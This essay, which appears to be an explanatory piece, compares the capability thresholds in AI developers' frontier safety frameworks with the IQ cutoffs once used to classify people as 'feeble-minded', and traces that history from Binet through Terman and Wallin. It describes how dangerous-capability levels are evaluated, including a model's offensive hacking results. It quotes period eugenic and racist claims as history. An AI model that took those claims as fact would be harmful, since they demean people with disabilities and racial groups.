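# Fixed score cutoffs for AI capability levels, compared with the IQ bands once used for intellectual disability

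## Cutoffs, IQ scores and AI capability levels

A cutoff, or cut score, is the score at which a person moves from one category to the next. Schools use cutoffs to pass or fail pupils, and licensing boards use them to decide who may practise medicine. Early in the twentieth century, American psychologists used them to sort people with intellectual disabilities, all then called "feeble-minded", into "idiots", "imbeciles" and "morons", technical terms that later became insults. The psychologists set the cutoffs first in mental age and later in IQ. A finding of feeble-mindedness could put a person in an institution and, in many American states, lead to forced sterilisation.

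Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promised stronger safeguards for any of their models that reaches one. They use test scores to help decide whether a model has reached a level. It is easy to call both these cutoffs and the IQ bands once used for intellectual disability "arbitrary", but the word covers several largely unrelated complaints.

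### Mental age and IQ

A person's mental age is the age at which the average child does as well on the test as that person. A ten-year-old who passes the tasks that the average seven-year-old passes, and nothing harder, has a mental age of seven. The same performance would be unremarkable in a six-year-old, so psychologists began to take actual age into account. The ratio IQ is mental age divided by actual age, times 100. The ten-year-old gets 7 ÷ 10 × 100 = 70, and the six-year-old gets 7 ÷ 6 × 100, or about 117.

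The ratio doesn't work for adults, because mental age stops rising at some point while actual age keeps increasing. A forty-year-old with a mental age of sixteen would have an IQ of 40, so testers had to divide adults' mental ages by a fixed number instead. A less obvious problem is that children's ratio IQs may spread more widely at one age than at another. If their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) were 12 points among six-year-olds and 20 among twelve-year-olds, fewer than 1 percent of the six-year-olds would score below 70, compared with nearly 7 percent of the twelve-year-olds.

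Modern tests therefore report a deviation IQ, which shows how far a person stands from the average of their own age group. The tester takes the number of points scored, subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplies by 15 and adds 100. If the group averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 12, a person who scores 36 points is two standard deviations below average and has an IQ of 100 − 2 × 15 = 70. Because scores follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of any age group falls below 70. The multiplier of 15 is also a convention. For some decades the Stanford–Binet, long the leading American test, used 16, which would give the same person an IQ of 68.

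### Benchmarks, thresholds and levels

The closest equivalent of an IQ test for AI models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score models, usually by the percentage solved. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards ("frontier" refers to the most capable current models). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe in it how they set and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories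 to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may then release the model only with protections against misuse that it judges sufficient, and must also guard the model more closely against theft. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

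Developers use a series of thresholds to sort models by what they can do into ordered classes called capability levels, or tiers. OpenAI's "Critical" level is above "High" and calls for safeguards even while the model is still in development. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because nothing in its procedure depended on them. Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels at first covered both models and safeguards, but have covered only safeguards since October 2024. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower levels, introducing Tracked Capability Levels beneath its existing Critical Capability Levels in an April 2026 update to an earlier post. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new levels trigger assessment and proportionate countermeasures once a risk becomes significant, before a model reaches the critical level.

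Under the IQ bands, people faced restrictions for low scores, whereas AI models face them for high scores. A test that understates ability does harm in both cases, by putting a capable person in a class meant for the incapable or by allowing a dangerous model to be released without safeguards. The risk of releasing a dangerous model is especially serious with a rule-out test, in which developers take a low score to show that a model is below a threshold.

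### Rank in a group, or a task done

Psychologists call a score norm-referenced if it shows how a person ranks within a group, and criterion-referenced if it shows whether the person can do a stated task. A badge for swimming fifty metres is criterion-referenced, and everyone in a class can earn it. If a prize goes only to the fastest tenth of the class, it is norm-referenced, and the other swimmers cannot win it however well they swim.

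Deviation IQ compares a person's test performance with that of others the same age. Performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade over the twentieth century, yet each time a publisher tested a fresh sample and reset the average to 100, about 2 percent of people again fell below 70. Clinicians now assess adaptive behaviour separately from IQ. This is how well a person manages the conceptual, social and practical demands of daily life, such as handling money, holding a job or crossing a city by bus. Mental age names a level of performance, but that level is the average for children of a given age, so it also depends on a group.

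A capability threshold such as OpenAI's is meant to be criterion-referenced, so every model on the market could cross it, or none. But most of the biological thresholds include a comparison, because developers want to know what a model adds to the help an attacker could get elsewhere. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compares these baselines. OpenAI used the tools of 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time. A moving baseline has a drawback familiar from renorming IQ tests. Each new model may look like a small step beyond existing tools while the absolute level of ability climbs. A fixed year avoids this, though the Forum doubts that it will stay sensible for long.

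### What "arbitrary" can mean

Sometimes the objection to a cutoff is only that it could just as well be somewhere else. The common speed limit in British towns is 30 miles an hour, or 48 kilometres an hour, and in French towns it is 50 kilometres an hour, because each country wanted a round number in its own units. A limit of 100 would kill a great many people and a limit of 5 would defeat the purpose of having cars, but within reasonable bounds drivers need a definite number more than they need any particular one. Specialists in educational testing have argued since the 1970s about how much this kind of arbitrariness discredits a cutoff.

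A different complaint is that the line divides a continuous range with no natural gap in it. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at eighteen, though nobody is noticeably more mature on that birthday than on the day before. This complaint often accompanies the one about placement, and people confuse the two, but a line can be open to only one of them. Lorries come in every height, for example, but the height of a low bridge largely determines where its limit must be. An IQ cutoff would have similar backing if people just above it could meet some demand of adult life that people just below it could not. An AI threshold would have such backing if there were a step in making a weapon that novices failed without the model's help and passed with it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for such steps through what it calls "bottleneck assessments".

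Another problem is false precision, which means stating a cutoff more exactly than the test can measure. An airline may charge for any bag over 23.0 kilograms but use scales that vary by half a kilogram, so the same suitcase can incur a fee on one weighing and not on the next. Test publishers express this variation in IQ scores as the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the score the person would average over many testings. With a standard error of 3 points, someone whose long-run average is 71 will score below 70 about one time in three. Switching to a different test can change a score more than retaking the same one. In a comparison of three well-known IQ tests, one pupil scored 90, 95 and 111. An AI model's score also depends on the tools and instructions that testers give it, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on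 what people may later get the model to do.

The last complaint is that the score may be a poor measure of what the category is meant to capture. This is the most serious complaint because moving the cutoff cannot fix it. If a country granted driving licences on the written theory test alone, some drivers would know every road sign but be unable to stop the car, and raising the pass mark would not help. Similarly, an IQ score may not reflect how well a person can manage in life, and an AI model's score may not reflect how dangerous the model is. The things that are easiest to measure about a model tend to be the worst guides to its danger. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point by comparing kinds of threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count but only loosely tied to risk. The likelihood and severity of a disaster are what everyone wants to know, but nobody can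 estimate them reliably. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise between measuring computing power and estimating risk directly.

These criticisms are separate, and answering one may not answer another. For example, an examiner can address false precision by testing twice and allowing a margin of error, but this doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

### Scores that define a class and scores that count as evidence

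A band of scores was one of several ways of defining the American classes of intellectual disability. Physicians and lawyers had used some of the class names long before tests existed, for people who could not look after themselves or whom the courts did not hold responsible for a crime. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who attached classes to ranges of IQ in 1916, relied partly on that older usage. But where the band was the definition, a person with an IQ of 68 belonged to the class below 70, whatever else was true of that person's life.

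AI developers, by contrast, mostly write the threshold in words and treat scores as evidence about whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance set in advance as a sign that a model may have the ability in question. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies with human participants. It bases its judgment on all the available evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision about safeguards.

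OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied this procedure to a model called Astra. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks. That score could not establish whether Astra met the threshold, because ExploitBench uses known flaws, and OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. So the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two new ones. It also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra broke into both. OpenAI then declared that Astra had met the threshold. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release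 while it strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at launch.

The comparison with the IQ bands depends on this difference between the definition of a level and the evidence for it. OpenAI could have set its indicative threshold on ExploitBench at 70 percent or at 90 without changing the definition of Critical, so an objection to the number challenges only the evidence. Definitions in words are imprecise too, however. Every biological threshold that the Frontier Model Forum compared depends on help that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must decide for themselves how much that is. It also concedes that a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. Some of the discretion involved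 in setting a numerical cutoff now goes into interpreting these adjectives, where it is harder to see. Microsoft defends its own worded thresholds as flexible while the science is young, which is reasonable, but flexibility also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has misjudged a model.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* points out that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers, which is closer to the older pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by a single general score and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not pass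 until they could monitor their models better. He expected further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, but said he did not know what they would be. Such a limit would resemble an IQ band more than any threshold described in words does, because it would mark off part of a general scale before anyone could name the abilities found there.

It would also need a common scale, which the developers do not have. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better at prediction. For example, if two models do equally well on a passage, each with a total penalty of 700 for wrong guesses, the one that cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens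 averages 0.70 per token, and the one that cuts it into 1,250 averages 0.56.

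## 1905 to 1916: how the IQ bands were drawn

### Three words without fixed boundaries

In October 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed a commission to plan schooling for children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission decided that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but it did not say what the examiner should do. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon took up that problem. French doctors already sorted such patients into three grades, "idiot", "imbecile" and "débile" (weak). They largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on where one ended and the next began. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, a translation of papers from 1905 to 1911, Binet and Simon (1916) complained that each doctor fixed the boundaries "according to his own fancy". They cited a child who arrived at the Vaucluse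 asylum with four certificates, each giving a different diagnosis: "imbecile", "idiot", "débile" and "degenerate".

This confusion made it impossible to tell whether a school had helped anyone. If one doctor graded a child on arrival and another on departure, an apparent improvement might only mean that the second doctor used milder terms. Binet and Simon suggested that even a single doctor might unconsciously grade patients low on entry and high on leaving, which would make the institution look more effective. They blamed the method of examination more than the words, because doctors relied on a general impression of the patient and could not name the signs that separated one grade from another.

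Their 1908 scale supplied such signs through a few short tasks for each age from three to thirteen, each placed at the age when normal children could manage it. A three-year-old was expected to point to nose, eyes and mouth and repeat two digits, a five-year-old to copy a square, and a seven-year-old to copy a diamond. A child's mental age was the age assigned to the hardest group of tasks the child could pass. Binet also used the scale to separate the old grades. He classed as an "idiot" someone who never got beyond the intelligence of a two-year-old, and as an "imbecile" someone who never reached that of an eight-year-old.

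### Goddard's tests at Vineland

Henry Goddard directed the research laboratory of the Training School at Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people classed as feeble-minded. When he read the 1908 scale, he thought it too simple to work and put the article aside for some weeks. Then he tried it on the school's residents and changed his mind. He described testing about 400 of them in a paper in the American Association for the Study of the Feeble-Minded's *Journal of Psycho-Asthenics* (bound volumes, 1909–1911). Only 26 had a mental age of ten or more, and none tested above twelve.

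Goddard looked for independent evidence that the scores were right. He read the list for each mental age aloud to the heads of department, and then to the teachers, and asked whether anyone on it seemed out of place. Somebody always objected to a name, but others always defended it, and every resident kept the mental age the test had given them. This was weak evidence, since the staff heard the test results before giving their own opinions. A puzzle in which residents fitted ten blocks into holes gave better evidence. Those with a mental age of two took 150 seconds on average, those with a mental age of three took 70, and the time kept falling until it reached 13 seconds at twelve. These times suggested that the scale ranked people sensibly, but their steady fall gave no reason to draw a line at one age rather than another.

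He also asked the staff what work each resident did. Residents with a mental age of one neither talked nor played, while all those at three talked. At five they tried to help, and one boy tried to make beds. At seven they dusted, rubbed floors and ran "little errands", and at eight they ran ordinary errands and did the simplest work in the barn. At nine they could do routine jobs under careful supervision. At twelve they weighed out groceries, used machinery and did housework with almost no supervision. With these descriptions, a parent or an employer could tell from a mental age what a person at that level could do, so mental age was partly criterion-referenced.

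Among older residents, however, mental age did not match the work they could do. Goddard found that a forty-year-old with a mental age of seven could do as much work as a twenty-year-old with a mental age of ten, and do it as well. He therefore left out most of the residents over twenty when he compared the groups. This was a serious omission because the scheme would soon be used to classify adults. Under it, the forty-year-old would be an "imbecile" and the twenty-year-old a "moron", although they did the same work.

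### The classification of 1910

The American Association for the Study of the Feeble-Minded appointed a committee on classification in 1909. Its members were used to grouping patients by physical condition, such as hydrocephalus (fluid on the brain) or an unusually small head. Walter Fernald, the chairman, objected that a patient with any of these conditions might have any degree of disability, so an outside doctor learned little from the condition's name. In April 1910 he proposed three grades based on intelligence alone, and said he would give each an arbitrary definition.

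Goddard replied with a scheme based on Binet's mental ages, and he thought two of its lines were natural. He argued that children begin to reason at twelve or thirteen, and that the highest class lacked this ability. The line between the middle and highest classes matched what he called an "old dictum" that the brain is fully developed at seven. But he placed that line between six and seven, while the scheme in the same letter put people with a mental age of seven in the middle class. For the lowest line he could suggest only speech, and he doubted that the search for natural divisions needed to go that far. Fernald and Goddard supported much the same classes but disagreed about whether they had any basis in human development.

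Goddard was the only committee member to attend the association's 1910 meeting in Lincoln, Illinois. The association discussed the letters there and adopted a classification that it called tentative, to be reconsidered over the following year. "Idiots" had a mental development no higher than that of a normal child of about two, "imbeciles" were above that level but no higher than about seven, and "morons" were above seven but no higher than about twelve. Each class could be split into low, middle and high grades. The association defined feeble-mindedness as a whole without using mental age, as arrested or imperfect mental development that left a person unable to compete on equal terms with normal people or to manage their affairs with ordinary prudence. The boundary between feeble-minded and normal, which was the most consequential, therefore had two definitions, this verbal one and a mental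 age of about twelve.

The upper limit, a mental age of twelve, came largely from testing people who already lived in institutions. Goddard had found nobody above it at Vineland. Edmund Huey, a psychologist at the Illinois state institution in Lincoln, had tested most of the brightest of its 1,300 residents, and only two reached thirteen. Huey thought the limit should be low enough to make institutional care advisable. He based it on current practice and remarked that it was a little lower in France. Binet had set his own standard by asking whether a person could live as a labourer in Paris. Huey added that an intelligence normal in a labourer would count as retarded in a lawyer. The limit described where institutions had stopped admitting people, but it was becoming a rule for whom they should admit. Huey already called it a "dead-line" and wanted to prevent anyone below it from having children.

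A. C. Rogers, the journal's editor, explained the new vocabulary in *The New Classification (Tentative) of the Feeble-Minded* (1910). The English used "mental deficiency" for the whole range of disability, so they could keep "feeble-minded" for its mildest form. Americans could not easily do the same, because state laws had put "feeble-minded" into the names of nearly all their institutions. If they kept that word for the whole range, they needed another for the mildest class. Goddard had taken "moron" from the Greek for foolish, after considering "proximate", meaning nearly normal. Rogers thought two or three other Greek words might have done as well, so long as everyone agreed on one. Goddard also saw a public purpose in the name, because he believed the schools were full of such children and teachers were wasting their efforts trying to make them normal.

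Rogers cited two sets of results to support the classes. Goddard's test results for 400 children at Vineland agreed with how the staff there already graded them, and the psychologist Fred Kuhlmann had obtained satisfactory results with 150 children at Faribault, Minnesota. Both groups lived in institutions, and Rogers acknowledged that the scheme still needed norms from ordinary American schoolchildren to show how many of them would fall below the new lines. He also warned against letting untrained people make diagnoses. Courts often had to decide whether a person was mentally disabled, and he feared that charlatans would offer false test results to defend men accused of crimes against women in the highest of these classes of disability.

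### From mental age to IQ

Goddard's 1910 classification contained no IQs, because the quotient did not exist yet. Modern accounts often credit him with setting IQ bands that year anyway, including a band of 51 to 70 for "morons". The German psychologist William Stern proposed the quotient on 19 April 1912, according to the University of Würzburg. Psychologists had been subtracting mental age from actual age to see how far behind a child was. The encyclopedia entry *Stern, Louis William* credits him with the idea of dividing mental age by actual age instead.

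In 1915, Kuhlmann pointed out in *What Constitutes Feeble-Mindedness* that the mental-age cutoffs of 1910 could apply only to adults. Every newborn has a mental age of zero and would count as an "idiot", and the average child does not reach a mental age of twelve until the age of twelve. For children, some testers had adopted a rule that a delay of two years meant feeble-mindedness up to the age of nine, and a delay of three years meant it after that. Under this rule, a four-year-old was classed as feeble-minded only with a mental age of two or lower, an IQ of at most 50, while a sixteen-year-old was classed as feeble-minded with a mental age of thirteen, an IQ of 81. A fixed IQ cutoff removes that discrepancy, since an IQ of 75 means a delay of one year at age four, two years at eight and four years at sixteen.

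Kuhlmann proposed to treat people with an IQ of 75 or less as feeble-minded, those above 80 as normal, and those in between as doubtful. He tried these limits on 350 examinations at the Minnesota School for Feeble-Minded and found 17 residents who scored above 80. After reviewing their cases, he could not say with certainty that any of them was feeble-minded. Five were very young children who had been born there or had come in with their mothers, and he judged them normal. The check was one-sided, because he described no similar review of residents who scored below 75. He did acknowledge that the same examiner, testing the same person twice in a row, sometimes got results far enough apart to move that person from definitely feeble-minded to definitely normal.

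Such errors mattered more because Kuhlmann expected a great many people to score near the limit. The physician Alfred Tredgold had estimated from an English survey that there were about three "imbeciles" and twelve "morons" for every "idiot". Kuhlmann started from this estimate and supposed that the three classes together made up 1 percent of the population, or 16 people in every 1,600. Assuming that intelligence was spread symmetrically, he put another 16 people in three matching classes at the top. That left 784 people between the "moron" class and the average, 49 times as many as in the three graded classes combined. Kuhlmann concluded that borderline cases might outnumber all the graded ones many times over.

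The figure of 784 greatly exaggerates the number of doubtful cases because it includes everyone up to the exact average. Kuhlmann could have reduced it by dividing normal people into more grades. His underlying argument does not depend on the figure. The number of people at each score rises towards the average, so each time testers raise the limit by a point, they add more people than the previous point did and create more cases that are hard to decide.

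### Terman's norms and bands

Terman's norms, published the following year, support Kuhlmann but show a smaller effect. *The Measurement of Intelligence* (Terman, 1916) reported the IQs of 1,000 American schoolchildren, whom Terman and his students had tried to choose without favouring the bright or the dull. The lowest 1 percent scored 70 or below, the lowest 2 percent 73 or below, the lowest 3 percent 76 or below, and the lowest 5 percent 78 or below. Raising a cutoff from 70 to 76 would therefore triple the number of children at or below it. About four times as many children scored from 71 to 78 as scored 70 or below. Schools almost never enrolled children from the two lowest classes, but on Kuhlmann's figures including them would have added only a quarter of 1 percent.

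Under these norms, only 1 percent scored 70 or less, which on a bell curve implies a standard deviation of about 13, rather than the modern 15. Terman's cutoff of 70 therefore took in roughly half the share of the population that it would today.

Terman classed everyone with an IQ below 70 as definitely feeble-minded and called scores from 70 to 80 borderline. Within the feeble-minded group, he placed most "morons" between 50 and 70, "imbeciles" between "20 or 25" and 50, and "idiots" below that. Later accounts attributed Terman's bands to Goddard.

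Terman wrote that the boundaries between the IQ bands were "absolutely arbitrary, a matter of definition only", and kept the names because they were convenient and people would go on using them. The scores of the 1,000 children thinned out gradually on either side of the middle, with no gap that might separate the feeble-minded from the normal or the normal from the genius. He compared the task to sorting people into the abnormally short, the normal and the abnormally tall. The number of people counted as mentally defective would depend on the standard chosen. He did not concede that the test measured the wrong thing, and when teachers' estimates of their pupils disagreed with the scores, he blamed the teachers for forgetting how old the pupils were.

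Terman described the bands within feeble-mindedness as "not very secure" because nobody had worked out how intelligence grows in people so far below average. A ratio IQ stays constant only if a person's mental age keeps rising in proportion to actual age. Stern suspected that the more severe the disability, the earlier mental growth stopped. If he was right, a child's IQ would begin to fall once growth stopped, and the child could drop from one class into the next without losing any ability. Kuhlmann replied that no established facts supported Stern's view. He was retesting residents in Minnesota, and the early results suggested that many were still developing after fifteen.

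### Converting the 1910 limits

Terman divided every adult's mental age by 16, the age at which he assumed intelligence stopped growing. Dividing by 16 also converts the 1910 limits into IQs. Of the three limits below, the lower two are the mental ages at which the next class began, and the third is the highest mental age in the "moron" class.

| Class | Mental ages in 1910 | Limit to convert | Limit ÷ 16 × 100 | IQ limit in 1916 |
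|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Idiot" | up to 2 | 3 | 19 | 20 or 25 |
| "Imbecile" | 3 to 7 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| "Moron" | 8 to 12 | 12 | 75 | 70 |

The middle limits agree exactly and the lowest roughly, but the highest differ. An adult IQ of 70 corresponds to a mental age of about eleven years and two months, so Terman described the adult "moron" as having the intelligence of a child of about seven to eleven, where the association had gone up to twelve. An adult with a mental age of eleven and a half was feeble-minded by the 1910 rule but borderline by Terman's. The association's limit of twelve converts to an IQ of 75, or to 81 if "twelve" included everyone under thirteen. By Terman's norms, a limit of 75 includes between two and three times as many people as a limit of 70.

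The divisor was uncertain because, as Terman admitted, nobody knew exactly when intelligence stopped growing. Kuhlmann had divided by 15, which gives an adult with a mental age of twelve an IQ of 80, the score at which he no longer doubted that a person was normal. Terman divided by 16, which gives the same adult an IQ of 75.

The choice of scale could matter even more than the divisor. Earlier versions of Binet's test had too few hard tasks, so adults with the ability of twelve- or thirteen-year-olds could score a mental age of only about eleven. Terman compared results for 104 adults whose mental ages on his own revision were between twelve and fourteen, above the usual limit of feeble-mindedness. Half of them scored below twelve on Goddard's version. The shortage of hard tasks may also help explain why Goddard had found nobody with a mental age above twelve at Vineland, which had made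 twelve look like a natural limit.

### People classed against their scores

Terman accepted the usual definition of feeble-mindedness, which was being unable to manage one's own affairs, but he thought the public applied it too leniently. He believed hundreds of thousands of people with mild disabilities were going unnoticed. So he proposed also counting everyone with an IQ below 70 as feeble-minded, and left open whether the limit should be 75.

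Terman's case descriptions go beyond this rule. Three boys, A. W., H. S. and I. S., each had an IQ of about 75, in the borderline range, but Terman listed them among the feeble-minded, in a group he thought no competent judges could disagree about. He said that all three belonged in institutions. A. W. had pocketed a penny during the test and punctured bicycle tyres at school. H. S., a nervous boy from a highly educated family, was painfully aware that he could not learn and kept telling the examiner he had tried. S. F., a girl of seventeen, had a mental age of eleven and a half and an IQ of 72, between the old limit and the new. Terman described her under borderline cases but wrote that she was feeble-minded and "should be classed as such".

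M. P., a boy of fourteen, scored 77, only two points more than A. W. He was dependable, other children liked him, and Terman expected him to become an excellent labourer and pass as perfectly normal. His brother C. P. scored 78 and had similar prospects. Terman admitted that neither boy was feeble-minded by the usual definition, but insisted that a psychologist would not consider them normal. He claimed that their level of intelligence was very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families, and predicted that testing would reveal enormous racial differences. He regretted that society could not yet be persuaded to stop such people from having children.

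Terman said he treated similar scores differently because success in life also depends on character, health, industry and surroundings. He let these factors count mainly toward a label of feeble-mindedness. Poor conduct or poor health could lead him to classify a person with an IQ of 75 as feeble-minded, but none of his examples with a score below 70 avoided the label through good conduct. G. V., a quiet ten-year-old with an IQ of 65, excelled at writing, drawing and handwork, but Terman still classed the child as feeble-minded. He weighed the score against the rest of a person's life only when it was above 70.

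## 1916 to 1941: the first evidence against the cutoffs

### Six people in Iowa

Goddard had based the limit of twelve on tests of people who already lived in institutions. J. E. Wallace Wallin, a psychologist who directed a clinic for the St. Louis school board, applied it to people who were doing well outside institutions. By then, testers had declared thousands of prisoners, prostitutes and struggling pupils feeble-minded for having mental ages of ten to twelve. Wallin (1916), in *Who Is Feeble-Minded?*, argued that anyone who accepted this reasoning also had to apply it to a farmer or housewife with the same mental age and as little schooling.

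On a short visit to Iowa he tested four farmers, a housewife and a partly retired businessman, aged 37 to 65. He had known them for much of his life and was sure that none was feeble-minded. He used Binet's 1908 scale and Goddard's 1911 version of it, the usual American test for feeble-mindedness, and gave full credit for some answers that fell slightly short. On Goddard's version their mental ages ranged from 10.6 to 11.4, so all six fell below the limit of twelve and into the "moron" class.

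The businessman, "Mr. A", scored a mental age of 10.6. He had spent about three years at school, saved enough to live on, directed a bank and presided over a small town's board of education for ten years. All nine of his children finished high school, and two were assistant professors. "Mr. E", who scored 11.4, had six children and owned land worth $110,000. Wallin had no doubt that a tester who met Mr. A as a young man would have sent him to an institution.

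He then tested six students in St. Louis, most of them well above average at school. One had finished eleventh in a high school class of 97. On the stricter of two ways of counting, five of the six had mental ages below thirteen, so any tester who took "twelve" to include everyone under thirteen would have classed them as "morons". The scale had no tasks for ages thirteen and fourteen, so even good students had trouble scoring higher.

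Wallin's six Iowan cases disproved the claim that nobody below the limit can manage their own life, which testers relied on whenever they diagnosed someone from the score alone. The cases could not show how many people with a mental age of eleven manage their own lives, especially as Wallin had picked people who did. He concluded that psychologists should give up the limits of eleven and twelve, and perhaps ten, and call most people in that range backward or borderline.

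### Kohs's objections

Samuel Kohs, who ran the psychological laboratory at the Chicago House of Correction, replied two months later in a paper with the same title, *Who Is Feeble-Minded?* (Kohs, 1916). He complained that Wallin had used an outdated procedure, because Goddard had changed his advice in 1913 about the tasks above the twelve-year level. Wallin rescored his results without those tasks. No mental ages rose, most fell, and those of all six students dropped below twelve.

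Kohs also suspected that the two oldest Iowans would have scored higher in their youth. That was possible, but the other four were in their prime, and after the rescoring one of them, a farmer of 41, had a lower mental age than either of the oldest two. Kohs was plainly right to criticize Wallin for dividing mental ages by actual ages, which gave Mr. A an IQ of 17. Competent testers never divided by much more than 16. Wallin replied that he had meant the figure as an absurdity, and that with a divisor of 16 five of the six Iowans still had IQs below 75.

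Kohs's strongest evidence came from his own examination of 335 inmates aged 17 to 21, using Binet's scale and many other tests. He judged no one with a mental age of 10.6 or less to be normal, but he judged everyone with 11.6 or more to be normal. In between he found both normal and feeble-minded inmates, with six feeble-minded for every normal one at 10.8 and four normal for every feeble-minded one at 11.4. On these odds, Mr. A would count as feeble-minded and Mr. E would probably be normal.

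But prisoners are a poor sample for testing whether people with low scores can manage their lives, because most of those who manage well are not in prison. Kohs admitted that his group was highly selected, though he said other researchers had found nearly the same lower limit in very different groups. Wallin objected that any limit taken from inmates meant nothing until someone had checked it on people living successfully outside.

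Kohs insisted that no competent examiner would call Mr. A feeble-minded, given everything known about his life. Wallin thought this conceded the argument. If one man with a mental age of 10.6 could be called normal because of his good record, and another with the same score feeble-minded because of his bad one, then the diagnosis depended on the record. He demanded that "the rule must work both ways". He also reported that surveys of roughly similar offenders had found anywhere from about 5 percent to more than 85 percent of them feeble-minded, and he attributed much of the difference to the examiners.

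Kohs and Wallin also disagreed about how many testers applied the limits mechanically. Kohs thought very few did. Wallin quoted the rules of one of the country's largest school systems, which in February 1916 still required a pupil to be two years behind, or three for older children, to enter a class for the "subnormal". He also cited a field worker in Pennsylvania who had tested unmarried mothers and declared 98 percent of them feeble-minded.

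Wallin had provisionally set his own limit between mental ages nine and ten. Kohs pointed out a real weakness in it, which was that if the feeble-minded and the normal overlap, no single line can separate them, and an examiner needs two lines with a doubtful zone between them. He added that Wallin himself had diagnosed three people with mental ages of ten or slightly more as feeble-minded. Wallin replied that he had always meant a zone and objected only to diagnosing people from the score. By then Kohs accepted that some adults with mental ages of ten or eleven might not be feeble-minded, so he had given up most of the rule that Wallin had attacked.

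Wallin wanted psychologists to find out how much intelligence people need to earn a living in various occupations, and to set the limit there. By 1920 he had settled on a mental age of nine, according to Eugenical News' *The Moron*. He thought some people even at that level could support themselves and obey the law, though he doubted that they should marry and have children.

### Terman's two diagnoses

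In *The Binet Scale and the Diagnosis of Feeble-Mindedness*, published in the same journal, Terman (1917) agreed that no fixed score could decide whether a person was fit to live in freedom. He attributed much of the dispute to two meanings of "feeble-minded". Psychologists used it for people below some point on a scale, while nearly everyone else used it for people whose weak minds kept them from getting on in the world. Terman thought the second meaning was too vague for science. Getting on also depends on health, looks, inherited money, helpful friends and the economy, so the number of people counted as feeble-minded would change with food prices or sentiment on Wall Street.

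He therefore proposed two diagnoses. A person was "intellectually feeble" if they scored below an agreed point, and "socially feeble" if they could not cope where they lived. The first diagnosis was absolute, but the second might change if the person moved. Terman imagined an examiner reporting that someone was socially feeble in their present surroundings but would be socially normal among unskilled workers in another part of the country. Under this scheme, a man like Mr. A could be both intellectually feeble and socially normal.

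Terman compared the first diagnosis to a doctor's tests for tuberculosis and the second to a forecast of whether the patient would recover. The comparison fails for the cutoff, as he partly admitted in a footnote, because intellectual feebleness is a matter of degree and having tuberculosis is not.

He called the choice of cutoff "purely a matter for arbitrary agreement", because the scores had no natural gap. He wanted it near the level at which the public already recognised people as socially incompetent, and for adults he proposed a mental age of eleven on his own revision of the scale, an IQ of about 69. He expected this cutoff to include nearly everyone who was socially feeble, along with a fairly large number of people who coped because they had easy lives or other strengths. He thought a higher one would include too many people who coped.

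Terman also chose not to set the line lower, partly because he still considered the public's standard "lamentably low" and hoped that psychologists would raise it. He knew a man with a mental age of about eight who supported himself by unskilled labour, but he counted him as feeble-minded anyway.

In support, he reported tests of people in different occupations. The two largest groups were streetcar conductors and unemployed men who moved from place to place.

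| Mental age | 154 unemployed men | 82 streetcar conductors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11 | 13 (8%) | 1 (1%) |
| Below 12 | 29 (19%) | 4 (5%) |
| Below 13 | 46 (30%) | 19 (23%) |
| Below 14 | 73 (47%) | 38 (46%) |

None of 30 businessmen with little schooling tested below a mental age of twelve, and none of seven engine drivers tested below fourteen. One streetcar worker, who tested near ten, had a long record of inefficiency and had recently lost his job after running over a man.

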